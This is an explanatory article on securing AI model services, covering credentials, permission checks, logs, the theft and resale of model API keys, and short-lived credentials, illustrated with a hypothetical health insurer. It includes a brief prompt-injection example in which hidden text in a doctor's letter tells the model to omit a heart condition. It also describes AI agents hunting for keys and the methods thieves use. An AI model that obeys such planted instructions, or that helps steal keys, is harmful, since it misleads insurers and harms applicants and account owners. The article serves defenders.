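# Securing access to AI model services: authentication, audit logs and compliance evidence

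## The parts of a model service and who is allowed to call it

A model service runs an AI model and answers requests over a network. At most companies that use large AI models, software sends text to a service run by the model's developer or a cloud company and gets text back. These companies never hold a copy of the model. Other companies download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run the service themselves. A request and its response together are an inference call, and programs make these calls through an API (application programming interface).

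Securing a model service involves deciding who and what may call it, recording the calls, and being able to show an auditor or regulator that the controls and records worked. Much of this is ordinary computer security, but requests to a model are free text. A single request can carry an entire medical file out of a company, and the model may act on instructions in the text no matter who put them there. Access controls help a good deal with preventing such leaks, but much less with stopping the model from following instructions it shouldn't.

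A hypothetical health insurer operates in the European Union and the United States. It uses models to summarise medical files when it assesses an applicant's risk and sets a price. Its software makes a million inference calls a day, close to twelve a second, by three routes. Some calls go to a cloud-hosted model on a service such as Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers. Some go straight to a developer's own API, such as Anthropic's Claude API. The rest go to an open-weight model that the insurer runs on its own servers with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. The medical files are kept in a document store, which the insurer's application searches.

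### One call, from the underwriter to the logs

An underwriter, the employee who assesses the risk, signs in to the insurer's application and asks for a summary of an applicant's heart problems. The application searches the document store, finds a few letters and test results, and combines them with the question and some standing instructions in a single request. It attaches a credential and sends the request to one of the three services.

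The underwriter's browser is not involved in that last step. Anthropic's *Authentication*, a page of its developer documentation, advises customers to call the API from their own back end, the part of an application that runs on the company's servers, because anyone who uses a web page can read a key in that page's code. The service enforces this for organisations that have switched on zero data retention or the Compliance API (Anthropic's interface for audit data) by rejecting requests that come directly from a browser, even with a valid key.

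The model service therefore receives requests from the application, not directly from the underwriter. This makes the application the principal, the security term for the person, program or agent in whose name a request arrives. The application will normally have a service account, which is a named identity for a program, separate from any person's account. The drawback for the insurer is that twelve hundred underwriters may share one application, and the provider's records will typically show a single service account making all of their calls.

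The service first checks the credential, a step called authentication. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards institute's 2025 guidelines on digital identity, defines authentication as proving "possession and control" of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic device, that belongs to a particular account. The simplest credentials can prove only possession, so a thief who copies a key can use it just as its owner does. NIST reserves the word "credential" for the record that ties an identity to its authenticator, but people who run model services use it for whatever a principal presents to prove its identity. That may be an API key, a secret string that lets anyone who holds it call the service and that often never expires. It may also be a certificate, or an access token, which works only for a limited time and a limited set of actions.

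A valid credential isn't always tied to a particular user or service account. On Anthropic's platform, a personal key acts as its user and a service account key acts as its service account, and each stops working when the organisation removes that identity. An older type, the workspace key, is tied only to a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's organisation, and keeps working after the employee who created it has left. Anthropic still accepts workspace keys but advises customers to replace them.

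Next comes the permission check, or authorization: the decision whether this principal may do this particular thing. AWS's *How IAM works* describes the check on the cloud route, where IAM (Identity and Access Management) is the part of AWS that makes the decision. AWS gathers a "request context" consisting of the action, the resource, the principal, data about the environment such as the IP address and the time, and data about the resource. It then looks up every policy that applies and works through a few rules:

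- AWS denies a request unless some policy explicitly allows it.
- Where the customer has also set wider limits, for instance for its whole organisation, those must allow the request too.
- One explicit denial in any policy overrides every permission.

If the insurer's policy lets the underwriting application call one model, a call to any other model fails by default, even if no rule forbids it. The root user, the identity created with the customer's account, is generally exempt from this default denial within that account, which is a good reason not to use it for daily work.

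An operator can usually tell which of the two checks failed from the status code. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, 401 means a problem with the key, which may be malformed, revoked or expired, while 403 means that the key lacks permission for the resource. However, when a key names a workspace that its account isn't allowed to access, the API returns 404, as it would for a workspace that doesn't exist. This presumably stops outsiders from finding out which workspaces exist, but it also means that a count of 403 errors misses some refused requests.

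Once both checks pass, the model processes the text and the service returns an answer with a request ID, a unique string that ties the call to its log entries. A customer who buys Anthropic's platform through AWS gets two request IDs, one for looking up the call in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, and one for asking Anthropic's support staff about it. The insurer's application should store the ID with the underwriter's name, since the service has no other way to connect the two. It should also record whether the full answer arrived, because when a service streams its answer piece by piece, an error can occur after it has sent the success code.

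When the insurer runs a model on its own servers, it has to build much of this machinery itself. vLLM has an optional key check, but vLLM's *Security* warns operators not to rely on it alone. The check covers only some of the server's addresses. Others accept requests without a key, including some that run the same model and some that pause it or replace its weights. vLLM recommends putting a reverse proxy in front of the model. This is a server that passes on only the types of request the operator has listed and adds its own authentication, rate limits and logging. Some companies put one AI gateway in front of all their routes. The gateway is a server between applications and model services that holds the credentials, applies limits and records the traffic.

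A call and the settings around it can leave traces in three kinds of log.

- **Administrative log.** This is a record of changes to users, keys, permissions and settings. An entry in Anthropic's version, as Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* describes it, gives the time, the type of activity and the actor, usually with an IP address.
- **Access log.** This is a record of who made which inference call, when and from where, without the text exchanged. It would show that the underwriting application called a certain model at 10:14, but not what it asked.
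- **Content log.** This is a record of the prompts and responses themselves. For the insurer it amounts to a second collection of medical records, and needs at least as much protection as the first.

A customer that has one of these logs may not have the others. Anthropic states that its Compliance API, the source of the administrative log, does not log customers' interactions with the model, and recording starts only when the customer has the feature enabled. An insurer that enabled only this log would know who had created each key, but the log would not show what the model was asked to do in a million requests a day.

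### Administering the service and using it

Calling the model counts as use, while creating a key, adding a colleague or changing a log setting is an administrative action. The underwriting application only needs to call the model. The harm from a lost credential depends heavily on which kind of access it allows. An intruder can run the model at the insurer's expense with a credential for use, and may be able to let in accomplices or change what the logs record with an administrative one.

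Providers differ in how strictly they separate admin keys from ordinary ones. OpenAI's separation is complete in at least one direction, since its *Administration Overview* states that admin keys work only for administration. Anthropic separates them less strictly. Its *Admin API* lists special admin keys, which only an administrator can create, but the interface also accepts an ordinary personal or service account key that isn't restricted to one workspace. Such a key has all the permissions of its account, so an administrator at the insurer who creates an unrestricted key for a small reporting script also gives the script administrative permissions, perhaps without noticing. Restricting the key to a single workspace prevents this.

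Anthropic's Admin API can only read, rename, enable or disable existing API keys. No credential can use it to create a new one, so someone has to do that in the web console. However, the Admin API can also invite new members and give them a role that includes managing keys, which weakens this restriction.

Creating a long-lived API key on AWS requires separate permissions. AWS automatically attaches a standard policy to the user who owns the key, and for Bedrock this policy covers the service's core operations. The insurer should read the policy before handing out the key, because it may allow more than a particular application needs.

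Some administrative actions that look minor have wide effects. AWS's *Data retention* describes a single API call that sets whether AWS may keep the text of prompts and answers for an entire account in one geographic region. When the setting appeared in June 2026, the security research firm Securosis objected that any principal holding one of the relevant keys could change a company's data governance before its security team had heard of the feature. That seems somewhat overstated, since a key can make the change only if its policy grants a specific permission. AWS also documents a rule that a customer can use to forbid every setting except zero retention across its organisation. However, the customer has to know about the rule and put it in place, and Securosis reports that the guidance was not available on launch day.

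### Who is responsible for what

Cloud companies call the division of security duties between themselves and their customers "shared responsibility". AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* makes the company responsible for security "of the cloud" and the customer for security "in the cloud". AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the Bedrock service. The insurer is responsible for its content and, according to AWS's *Data protection*, for the security configuration of the services it uses. Microsoft's customers are likewise responsible for identity and access management, however they deploy the company's AI products.

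| | Cloud-hosted model | Developer's own API | Insurer's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and serving software | Cloud company | Developer | Insurer |
| Training the model and documenting its weaknesses | Developer | Developer | Developer, though the insurer must choose and test the model |
| Keys, permissions and log settings | Insurer, with the cloud company's tools | Insurer, with the developer's tools | Insurer, with tools it installs itself |
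| The application and its access to medical files | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

The bottom two rows hardly change from left to right. If the insurer moves from its own servers to a cloud service, it has much less engineering to do, but it still has to decide which application may call which model and notice when a log is off.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, is based on the principle that every component should have exactly one accountable party, but its chart for managed platforms marks the customer's part as "shared" in three of five layers (information, application and platform). Responsibility for documents that an application retrieves and adds to a prompt is also shared. Where responsibility is shared, the insurer should read the contract and write down who does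 what before an incident occurs.

### What access control cannot do

Suppose an underwriter who is authorized to use the application asks it for a plausible medical reason to charge an unwelcome applicant more. The credential is valid and the policy allows the call. The request context that AWS describes does not include the prompt text, so the permission check cannot distinguish this request from an honest one. Providers run separate filters that read the text and may catch some abuses. But under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the customer is responsible for both what its users enter and what the model generates.

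The other gap can be exploited without a dishonest employee. Suppose an applicant submits a doctor's letter that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction for the model to leave the heart condition out of its summary. The application retrieves the letter from the document store and sends it to the model with everything else, under the application's own valid identity. Planting instructions in text that a model will read is called prompt injection. Both checks correctly pass, and the access log shows an ordinary call from the application. Only a content log would contain the planted line.

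AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. It compares the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. The vendor supplies a secure database, and the customer writes an application that keeps such commands out of it. The comparison favours the vendor a little, because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart, whereas a language model receives both as text and nobody has yet found an equally reliable way to separate them. CoSAI spreads accountability more widely. In its example of a chatbot that leaks personal data after an injection, the model's developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility, the cloud company for isolating its tenants from each other, the application's developer for input checks and data access, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and deciding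 what the chatbot could reach.

Access control still helps with those last two duties. If the underwriting application can search the whole document store, a planted instruction may bring other people's medical histories into the answer. Restricting the application to the file of the applicant under review means the instruction may spoil only one summary, though that is still serious when the summary is used to set a price.

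## How access to models is stolen and resold

Many thieves who steal credentials like the insurer's only want to run the model at the owner's expense, not to read medical files. Any company with a working key can therefore be a target. Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking (an LLM is a large language model), after cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

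### Why a key is worth money

Providers charge for model use by the token, which here means a small chunk of text, not an access token. Long prompts and answers cost more than short ones, and newer models usually cost more per token. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research and incident response arm, explained in August 2026 that many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can use, because a limit might interrupt a customer's work. They bill for the total at the end of the cycle. A thief with a key to such an account can therefore run up unlimited charges, and the owner may not find out until the invoice arrives.

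A small team of developers in Mexico normally paid Google about $180 a month for its Gemini models. After someone stole their API key, they owed $82,000 within 48 hours, nearly seven thousand times their usual rate of spending. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* relies on the developers' own account. They said that nothing stopped the calls automatically and that Google's support staff had offered no meaningful resolution. Unit 42 found that victims have very little chance of recovering the money.

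Stolen access is also easy to sell. A model key can go straight into a reseller's pool, whereas someone who copies a customer database has to find a buyer. In some of Unit 42's cases, stolen keys reached a pool within minutes.

### How the trade grew

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024 after it saw intruders use stolen cloud credentials to run models. It first estimated that an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. That September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for an intruder using the most expensive models. Both figures were calculated from possible heavy use, and no victim had necessarily received such a bill. The traffic Sysdig recorded was lighter than the estimates assumed, but it came in bursts. Of some 85,000 requests to Amazon Bedrock, 61,000 arrived within three hours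 on 11 July 2024.

About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig examined were role-play, much of it sexual. In one prompt, a student in Russia, where Amazon restricts its services, asked for help with a university project on chatbots. So some users wanted a free model, while others could not legally buy one. Sysdig could read these prompts only because the intruders had left the content log on. Other intruders avoided accounts that had the log on, or switched it off, so the sample probably leaves out the more careful ones.

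In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it later named Storm-2139. The company accused the members of using keys stolen from customers to sell access to its Azure OpenAI service, along with tools for bypassing its safety filters.

The next well-known case was Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which researchers described in early 2026. Its operators used Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines, to find unprotected model servers. They tested what each server could run, then sold access through a marketplace called silver.inc, which accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. They found customers on Telegram and Discord. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, calls this the first such operation with a clear marketplace and known operators. That is debatable, since Microsoft's earlier lawsuit also concerned resale.

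### Where the keys come from

Many owners publish their keys by accident. To measure how often this happens on websites, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the landing pages of about ten million sites for strings that looked like keys. The pages came from the September 2025 crawl of the HTTP Archive, which records everything a browser loads when it opens a popular site. The search found about two million candidates, most of them ordinary strings that happened to match the format of a key. The researchers made a harmless test call with each candidate to see whether the service accepted it, and found 1,748 valid keys to 14 services.

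OpenAI, the only one of the fourteen services that is purely an AI service, accounted for 181 valid keys on 256 websites. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba, which sell access to models among other things, accounted for another 385 keys, but the test calls did not establish whether those keys could run a model. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many model keys are exposed. It is also a lower bound for exposed keys of all kinds, because the researchers checked only services where they could safely confirm that a key worked.

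Across all fourteen services, the keys stayed on public pages for 12 months on average, with a wide spread. The OpenAI keys were exposed for less time. Most of the exposures were in JavaScript files, and 62% of those were in bundles that build tools create when a developer prepares a site for release. A company that scans only its source code can miss keys in these bundles.

When Demir and colleagues wrote to the owners, about half of the exposures disappeared within two weeks, but only about a quarter of the keys stopped working. Deleting a key from a page does not revoke it, and cached or archived copies of the page may still contain it. If the insurer finds one of its keys in public, it should first revoke the key, then remove it from the page.

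Thieves can act much faster than the owners of the credentials they steal. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment with decoy servers (honeypots) offering files of fake AWS credentials that raised an alarm when anyone used them. Over six days, a thief using machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 of these credentials and tried them on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of each theft, presumably to check that they worked. Such tests leave traces in the owner's logs. The thief's script disguised its traffic as visits from AI companies' web crawlers and requested files with names such as ".env.openai" and ".env.anthropic", where developers often keep keys. One operator carried out all of these thefts, so ten seconds may not be typical.

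According to Unit 42, thieves also actively steal keys through phishing, malware that copies saved passwords, and malicious packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript components. Some of these packages infect whatever the developer publishes next and steal credentials from each new machine they reach.

A privileged developer account is worth more than a single key because an intruder can use its administrative permissions to create new keys, switch on more models, remove billing limits and turn off alerts and logs.

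AI gateways are an obvious target because they hold the keys to every service behind them. In November 2026 Amazon reported that attackers had used AI agents to try to find such keys. Moses wrote on the AWS security blog that Amazon's decoy servers had captured the agents' requests between 3 October and 5 November. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses). Some of the decoys imitated a model's API, and the agents used them as if they were real. Each request included the earlier conversation, so Amazon obtained the agents' instructions, the tools they had used and their progress.

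GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026) describes an operation that used AI agents mainly to steal model keys. The agents attacked gateways such as LiteLLM, One API and New API, and tools for building AI applications such as Dify and Langflow. They took over installations that nobody had finished setting up, and searched public code, software packages and container images for leftover keys. The operation sorted its finds into three grades: leads, working keys, and keys whose details, such as the remaining balance, had been confirmed. The attackers then added stolen keys to their own gateway and used them to run agents that searched for more keys.

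Amazon attributed the activity with medium confidence to several China-linked groups, based on prompts in simplified Chinese and Chinese time zone settings. It found the methods new only in their speed and persistence. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that the evidence comes from decoys, not from an investigation at a victim. The decoys provide good evidence of what the attackers tried to do, but they don't show how many companies lost keys.

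Some thieves don't need a key because they use model servers that have been left open. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on 14 decoys that looked like misconfigured model servers and gateways, some of them imitating vLLM, the program that the insurer runs. The first malicious request came within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses sent a request to generate anything, and roughly three quarters of all requests were checks of which models and software versions were there. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, builds fraud detection, and it set up the decoys to look inviting, so its numbers measure how much scanning goes on, not how many real servers thieves are using. Even so, someone could find a server that the insurer leaves open for only an afternoon.

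### Brokers and resellers

The person who steals a key often isn't the one who sells the model access. Unit 42 found access brokers selling corporate developer accounts on dark web marketplaces. Google's investigators also saw some groups breaking in and others running the resale business. Resellers place a server between their paying customers and the official provider. Google calls these servers "LLM Mixers", and Unit 42 calls the services "transfer stations".

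A sale typically works like this:

1. The customer buys credits, often anonymously, and receives a key that the reseller has issued.
2. The customer's software sends its prompts to the reseller's server.
3. The server picks a real key from its pool, which may hold keys from many victims, and uses it to forward the prompt to the provider.
4. The server passes the answer back and deducts the usage from the customer's credits.

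The provider sees a valid key and the address of the reseller's server, but not the customer. The server switches between the keys in its pool, so the customer may never notice if a victim revokes one.

Many transfer stations run on new-api or one-api, open-source proxy programs that handle most of these tasks. The agents in Amazon's report attacked the same software. Some of the keys they found may therefore have already been stolen and added to a reseller's pool.

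Some resellers have other sources of supply. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes Ecomagent.in, a service that attributes its low prices to the free credits AI companies give to start-ups. These are worth up to $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic. Fraudsters use bots to register fake accounts, then pool the credits and route their customers' prompts through the accounts. Okta also found a service called Poison Claude, whose operators had accidentally exposed data showing nearly 900 active users. Customers of such services cannot easily tell whether their access was stolen from a company or obtained through a fake start-up.

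Many customers are developers who want a lower price or live where the providers don't sell. Unit 42 says rival states could also use transfer stations to train their own models on the outputs of better ones, though it gives no specific case. Customers take a risk too, because the reseller can send their prompts to a worse model than they paid for and can read everything that passes through. If an employee of the insurer used one of these services to summarise medical files more cheaply, the files would go to an unknown reseller who may well be a criminal.

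### What the victims paid

The largest published losses appear in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated during the year. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents, as Muncaster reported in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, across North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

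One reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single victim with almost $1 million in charges, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, identifies the reseller as Jet Night and links it to more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours. At $60 each, Jet Night would have had to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to bring in as much as the victim was charged. It could offer unlimited use at that price because it didn't pay for the models.

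Half a million calls in eight hours is about 17 a second, far more than the Mexican developers would normally make. The insurer already makes about 12 calls a second, so the same burst would raise its traffic to roughly two and a half times the normal level. That increase should be visible, but it would stand out far less, and a theft a tenth that size might be mistaken for a busy morning's traffic.

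Unit 42 also reports losses of nearly a million dollars before discovery and containment. Neither firm names its clients, so the two reports could include some of the same cases. More importantly, both firms count only cases they were hired to investigate, and companies are more likely to hire investigators after a large loss. The reports therefore show that a victim can lose about a million dollars, but they can't be used to estimate a typical loss. They also can't be used to estimate the odds of becoming a victim, because neither firm knows how many companies use models without trouble.

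Intruders actively keep their victims' bills growing. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on UNC6993, a group that tried to create more keys and enable related services in victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another attacker signed victims up for pay-as-you-go contracts and chose premium models. To get around rate limits, this attacker repeatedly created service accounts and deleted them soon afterwards, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". The attacker also watched the billing page to see how much the victim owed.

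In several of Google's incidents, the victim had never activated the AI services that the intruders used. Sysdig had warned in 2024 that leaving models switched off does not protect an account, because an intruder with enough permissions can switch them on. The insurer therefore has to watch more than the accounts behind its underwriting application, since an intruder could run up the same bill through an old cloud account that hosts only the company's careers page.

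## Giving applications credentials that expire

Jet Night sold unlimited use of models by the month through stolen access, so a key that stopped working ten minutes after the theft would have been almost worthless to it. The insurer can't guarantee that nobody will copy its credentials, but it can choose ones that soon expire or that don't work on a stranger's machine.

API keys and access tokens are usually bearer credentials, which work for anyone who sends them. Some services also let a program prove that it holds a secret without sending it. The table lists six choices in rough order of strength.

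| Credential | What a thief gains | For how long | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent API key | Everything the key allows, from any machine | Until someone revokes the key | Almost nothing at first; later, the work of finding and replacing every copy |
| API key with an expiry date | Everything the key allows, from any machine | Until the expiry date, often months away | Replacing the key on time, or an outage on the day it expires |
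| Short-term key | The permissions of whoever created the key | Up to 12 hours on Amazon Bedrock | Generating a new key at least twice a day |
| Signed request (the program signs each request with a secret it never sends) | From a copied request, only the chance to repeat it | About five minutes on AWS | A signing library in every application |
| Client certificate (the program proves that it holds a private key) | Nothing, unless the thief also copies the private key | Until the certificate expires or the service stops trusting it | Issuing, installing and renewing certificates |
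| Workload identity federation (the program exchanges an identity it already has for an access token) | The permissions of one service account | Usually minutes or an hour | Setting up rules at each provider and keeping the identity provider running |

The order is rough because much depends on how a company stores its secrets. If a program signs its requests with a permanent secret, nobody can copy that secret from network traffic. But someone who copies it from a disk can use it for as long as they could use a stolen permanent API key.

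Expiry dates measured in months help more when a thief is slow to use a stolen key. A 90-day limit would have made no difference to the thief who took fake AWS credentials from decoy servers and tested them within ten seconds. It would help protect the keys that sit on public web pages for a year on average. Someone who finds a 90-day key at a random point in its life can still use it for another 45 days on average.

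Somebody also has to set the expiry date. Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* describes a limit that administrators can place on how long new keys stay valid, but this limit is off by default. When it is on, a key created without an expiry date gets the latest date the policy allows. Anthropic's key records have a field for the expiry date, according to its *Retrieve API Key (Admin API)*, so an administrator can at least look for keys that have none.

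### Amazon Bedrock's two kinds of key

AWS added API keys to Bedrock in July 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock introduces API keys for streamlined development*, 2025). Before that, programs called Bedrock with AWS's general credentials, which take longer to set up.

A long-term key belongs to an IAM user, an identity with its own permissions in the customer's AWS account. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*, generating a long-term key creates a dedicated user for it. AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock* lists the available lifetimes: 1, 5, 30, 90 or 365 days, a custom date, or no expiry, which AWS marks as not recommended. On the command line, the maximum is 36,600 days, or about a hundred years, but a key created there without a specified lifetime never expires.

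*A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, an analysis of both kinds of key by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the policy AWS attaches to the new user has "Limited" in its name but includes over half of Bedrock's privileges. A thief with a long-term key could even delete guardrails, the filters a customer places around a model. Wiz also found long-term keys in public GitHub repositories within two weeks of the launch. AWS has since started scanning those repositories for keys, and when it finds one, it restricts the user and alerts the customer. AWS recommends long-term keys only for trying out Bedrock.

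A short-term key lasts for 12 hours or for the rest of its creator's session, whichever is shorter, and works only in the AWS region where its creator generated it. It inherits its creator's permissions, so an administrator's short-term key may allow far more in Bedrock than a long-term key with a narrow policy. That makes it a poor choice for an administrator's quick test. A thief can also run up a large bill before the key expires. The thief who stole the Mexican developers' key spent about $1,700 an hour, which would come to roughly $20,000 over 12 hours.

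Developers generate short-term keys on their own machines by signing a web address in advance and encoding the result. Wiz points out that AWS therefore logs the use of a key but not its creation. The insurer can't list the short-term keys that exist at any moment. AWS confirms that the insurer can forbid their use but can't prevent their creation. For long-term keys, the insurer can also cap the age across the organisation, using a control that AWS (2025) added two months after the launch.

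A program that can generate a short-term key must already have AWS credentials, so it could sign its requests with those instead. Short-term keys are probably most useful for tools that can send a key but can't produce AWS signatures. If the underwriting application runs on AWS, it has little reason to use either kind of Bedrock key.

### Signed requests and client certificates

To sign a request, a program uses its secret key to calculate a short string, the signature, from the time and parts of the request. AWS repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the results differ. The program never sends the key, so a proxy or badly configured log that captures the request doesn't capture the key. Changing any signed part of the request makes the signature invalid. In most cases, AWS also rejects a request that arrives more than five minutes after its time stamp. Someone who copied a request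 from the insurer could resend it within those five minutes, but couldn't use it to ask the model anything else.

Signing requests takes more complex software than sending a bearer token, which only requires adding a single header. *AWS Creating AWS request signatures* (2021) explains that a program must put each request into a standard form before signing it, which in practice means using one of AWS's libraries.

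AWS also accepts requests signed with temporary credentials. For the insurer's Bedrock traffic, this is better than any API key because the requests don't contain the secret, and a copy stolen from the server expires by itself.

A client certificate ties a public key to a name. When the program connects, it proves that it holds the matching private key without sending it. Engineers call this mutual TLS because both sides show a certificate. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, only the server does. Once an administrator activates a trusted certificate for a project, OpenAI requires an accepted client certificate with every request there, in addition to the API key or access token, according to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*. A key that a developer accidentally publishes is then useless by itself. xAI offers a similar feature to enterprise customers on request, according to its *mTLS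 Authentication*.

The protection is much weaker if the private key and the API key are stored on the same disk, because an intruder on that server can copy both. Someone also has to issue the certificates and renew each one before it expires. Certificates may be easiest for the insurer to use on its own servers, where it controls both ends of the connection and can set the reverse proxy in front of vLLM to check them.

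### Workload identity federation step by step

A workload is a program that runs without a person signing in, such as the insurer's application. The application already has an identity in the system that runs it, such as a role on AWS or a service account in Kubernetes, software for running applications across many servers. Workload identity federation (WIF) lets the application use this identity to get a short-lived access token from the model service, so nobody has to store an API key. Anthropic made WIF generally available on 17 June 2026 (Anthropic, *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026), and OpenAI also supports it.

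An administrator first sets up three things. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* calls them an issuer, which is the identity provider whose signatures Anthropic should trust, a service account, and a federation rule that connects the two. OpenAI uses the same parts, though for its API it calls the rule a mapping. If the application runs on AWS, an exchange with Anthropic then works like this:

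1. The application asks AWS for a signed identity token, a short text in a format called JSON Web Token. The statements in it are known as claims. The issuer claim names the identity provider that signed the token, the subject claim names the workload (here the AWS role of the underwriting application), and the audience claim names the service that should accept the token. Other claims give the times of issue and expiry.
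2. The application sends the token to Anthropic with the ID numbers of the federation rule, the organisation and the service account. These numbers are not secret.
3. Anthropic checks the signature. AWS signs with a private key and publishes the matching public keys. Anthropic fetches the public keys, finds the one that the token refers to, and tests the signature with it. If anyone has changed a claim, the test fails. Anthropic also checks that the issuer claim is exactly the one the administrator registered and that the token hasn't expired.
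4. Anthropic compares the claims with the conditions in the rule. The rule might require the subject to be the role of the underwriting application and no other.
5. Anthropic confirms that the service account belongs to the workspace in the rule. The new token will act as this account.
6. Anthropic returns an access token, which the application sends with each inference call until the token is close to expiry. Then the application repeats the exchange.

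OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS* shows a sample identity token that expires 300 seconds after AWS issues it, which leaves a thief very little time to use it. The access token lasts longer and is usually the better target, because it is an ordinary bearer credential that works from other machines.

The access token's permissions depend on the rule as well as the account. According to Anthropic's *WIF reference*, by default the token has the same access as a workspace API key, including access to files and other resources in the workspace. A narrower setting allows little more than model calls, which are all the underwriting application needs.

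An application using Anthropic names a rule, and Anthropic tests only that one. For its API, OpenAI instead looks up the mappings for the identity provider and service account in the request, and issues a token only if exactly one active mapping matches. This difference will rarely matter, since OpenAI also allows only one mapping for each pair of provider and service account. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the process names a single rule, as with Anthropic.

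OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* requires the audience claim in every identity token, but Anthropic's reference doesn't list it among the required claims, and a rule can leave it unchecked. The insurer should check it anyway. If the application also sends identity tokens to a supplier's service, and Anthropic's rule checks only the subject, someone at the supplier could forward one of those tokens to Anthropic and receive an access token in the application's name.

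The two companies differ more clearly on certificates. Anthropic's guide covers only signed identity tokens, while OpenAI also lets an API workload use a client certificate for the exchange. OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* explains that the access token then replaces the API key, but the application must still present a certificate with each call. OpenAI doesn't bind the token to the certificate used to obtain it, so a thief who copied the token could use it with any other certificate that the project accepts.

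Only Anthropic accepts federated tokens for administrative work, and only if an administrator creates a rule allowing it by hand in the web console. OpenAI doesn't accept them for its Admin API, so a customer who automates administration there still needs an admin key.

### How long the access token lasts

Anthropic sets the lifetime of an access token to the lifetime in the rule, which can be anything from 60 seconds to 24 hours, or to twice the remaining life of the identity token, whichever is shorter. It never sets the lifetime below 60 seconds.

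Suppose the rule allows 3,600 seconds and the identity token has 600 seconds left. Twice 600 is 1,200, which is less than 3,600, so the access token lasts 1,200 seconds. If the identity token had 20 seconds left, doubling would give 40 seconds, but Anthropic would issue a token for 60 seconds.

OpenAI's access tokens last at most an hour and never outlive the identity token, so in the same example the access token would last no more than 600 seconds. Anthropic says its limit stops an access token from outliving the original identity "by more than a small margin". This understates the difference, since the access token in the example lasts twice as long as the identity token. By default, Anthropic rejects identity tokens issued for more than an hour. This keeps access tokens to about two hours, even when the rule allows 24 hours, unless an administrator has raised the limit on identity tokens.

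The insurer can shorten the lifetime of Anthropic's access tokens in AWS or in the rule. If it configures AWS to issue identity tokens for at most 300 seconds, the access tokens can't last longer than 600 seconds, whatever the rule allows. It can also set the lifetime to 600 seconds in the rule. Anthropic's set-up wizard fills in that value, and OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference* suggests it as a starting point. If an administrator creates an Anthropic rule through the API without stating a lifetime, it defaults to an hour.

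Shorter token lifetimes require more exchanges, but the number stays small. Anthropic's software library first tries to renew a token two minutes before it expires, so with 600-second tokens, each running copy of the application would make an exchange every eight minutes, or 180 a day. Fifty copies would make 9,000 a day, less than 1% of the insurer's million daily inference calls.

A bigger drawback is the dependence on other systems, including an identity provider that an application with a permanent key wouldn't need. If an exchange fails, the library keeps using the old token until 30 seconds before it expires, then reports an error. An outage that starts just as the application tries to renew could therefore stop the medical summaries after 90 seconds.

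Very short access token lifetimes can also cause failures. Anthropic normally accepts an identity token only once if it contains a unique ID. If Kubernetes writes a new identity token to a file once an hour but the access token lasts ten minutes, the library reads the same identity token again at the first renewal, and Anthropic rejects it. An administrator can switch this check off, but that removes the protection against reused tokens for every rule that relies on the same issuer. Having the platform replace the file more often is safer.

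The set-up work grows with the number of applications and providers. Davé, in *Anthropic Workload Identity Federation*, estimates that connecting one workload to Claude takes an afternoon, but argues that developers with dozens of workloads and several providers end up maintaining many separate sets of rules. Davé works for Aembit, which sells a central system for this, so he has a reason to stress the burden. His point still applies to the insurer, because a rule at Anthropic doesn't cover the insurer's calls to other services.

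### Moving an application from a key to federation

Anthropic accepts API keys and federated tokens side by side, so the insurer can move one application at a time. Anthropic's guide gives this order:

1. Set up federation and confirm that the rule matches the application's identity token. Leave the API key in place.
2. Check which credential the application is using. At this point it should still be the key.
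3. Remove the key from every place that supplies it to the application, and confirm that the application now uses federation.
4. Delete the key at Anthropic.

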